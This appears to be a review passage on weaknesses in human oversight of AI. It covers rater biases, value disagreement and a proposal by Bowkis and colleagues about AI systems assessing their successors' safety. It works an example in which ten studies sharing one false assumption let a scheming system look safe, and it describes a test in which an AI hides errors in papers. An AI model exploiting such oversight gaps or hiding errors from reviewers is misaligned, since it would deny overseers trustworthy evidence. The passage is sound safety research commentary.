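*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgments affect every stage of training and oversight, yet researchers have paid little attention to how people make them. It identifies five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgment, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise to check answers. Four of the five people who wrote it also appear on other work from the UK AI Security Institute.

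A related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, describes biases that psychologists have studied for decades. For example, an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and a number they have just seen can pull their estimates towards it. The proposal says that these biases affect the ratings developers use in training, but that researchers have rarely applied the research on them to ratings of open-ended text.

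The experiments on match statistics support part of this case, since they document shared mistakes about numbers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that errors people make under time pressure can become part of the AI system, and discusses using AI to support human judgment. The forensic research is less useful for disagreements about values, because most of its questions have a correct answer that can be calculated once the assumptions are fixed.

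Bowkis and colleagues apply the concern to AI systems that do safety research. Developers might ask one generation of AI to assess whether the next is safe, and people would then have to review the evidence. The AI could produce a convincing but overconfident assessment without intending to deceive, even if each study in it were sound.

Suppose ten studies each report a reassuring result. A safe system always produces that result, and a scheming one produces it a third of the time. If the studies are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 3^10, or about 59,000, in favour of safety. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming system would pass every time. The combined ratio falls to about 10. Starting from even odds, the chance that the system is scheming is about 1 in 11, compared with about 1 in 59,000 if the studies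 were independent.

Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that it may be harder to catch in AI research because copies of one model share training data and habits, produce far more studies than people can read, and may make errors unlike human ones. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but AI developers might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Asking an AI to pick out the few most important studies would shorten the review, but the reviewers would then depend on the AI's choice.

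The argument is a forecast and does not establish how often reviewers would miss a shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out. In one test, non-experts would use different review methods to assess research that specialists can check. In another, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI assistance.
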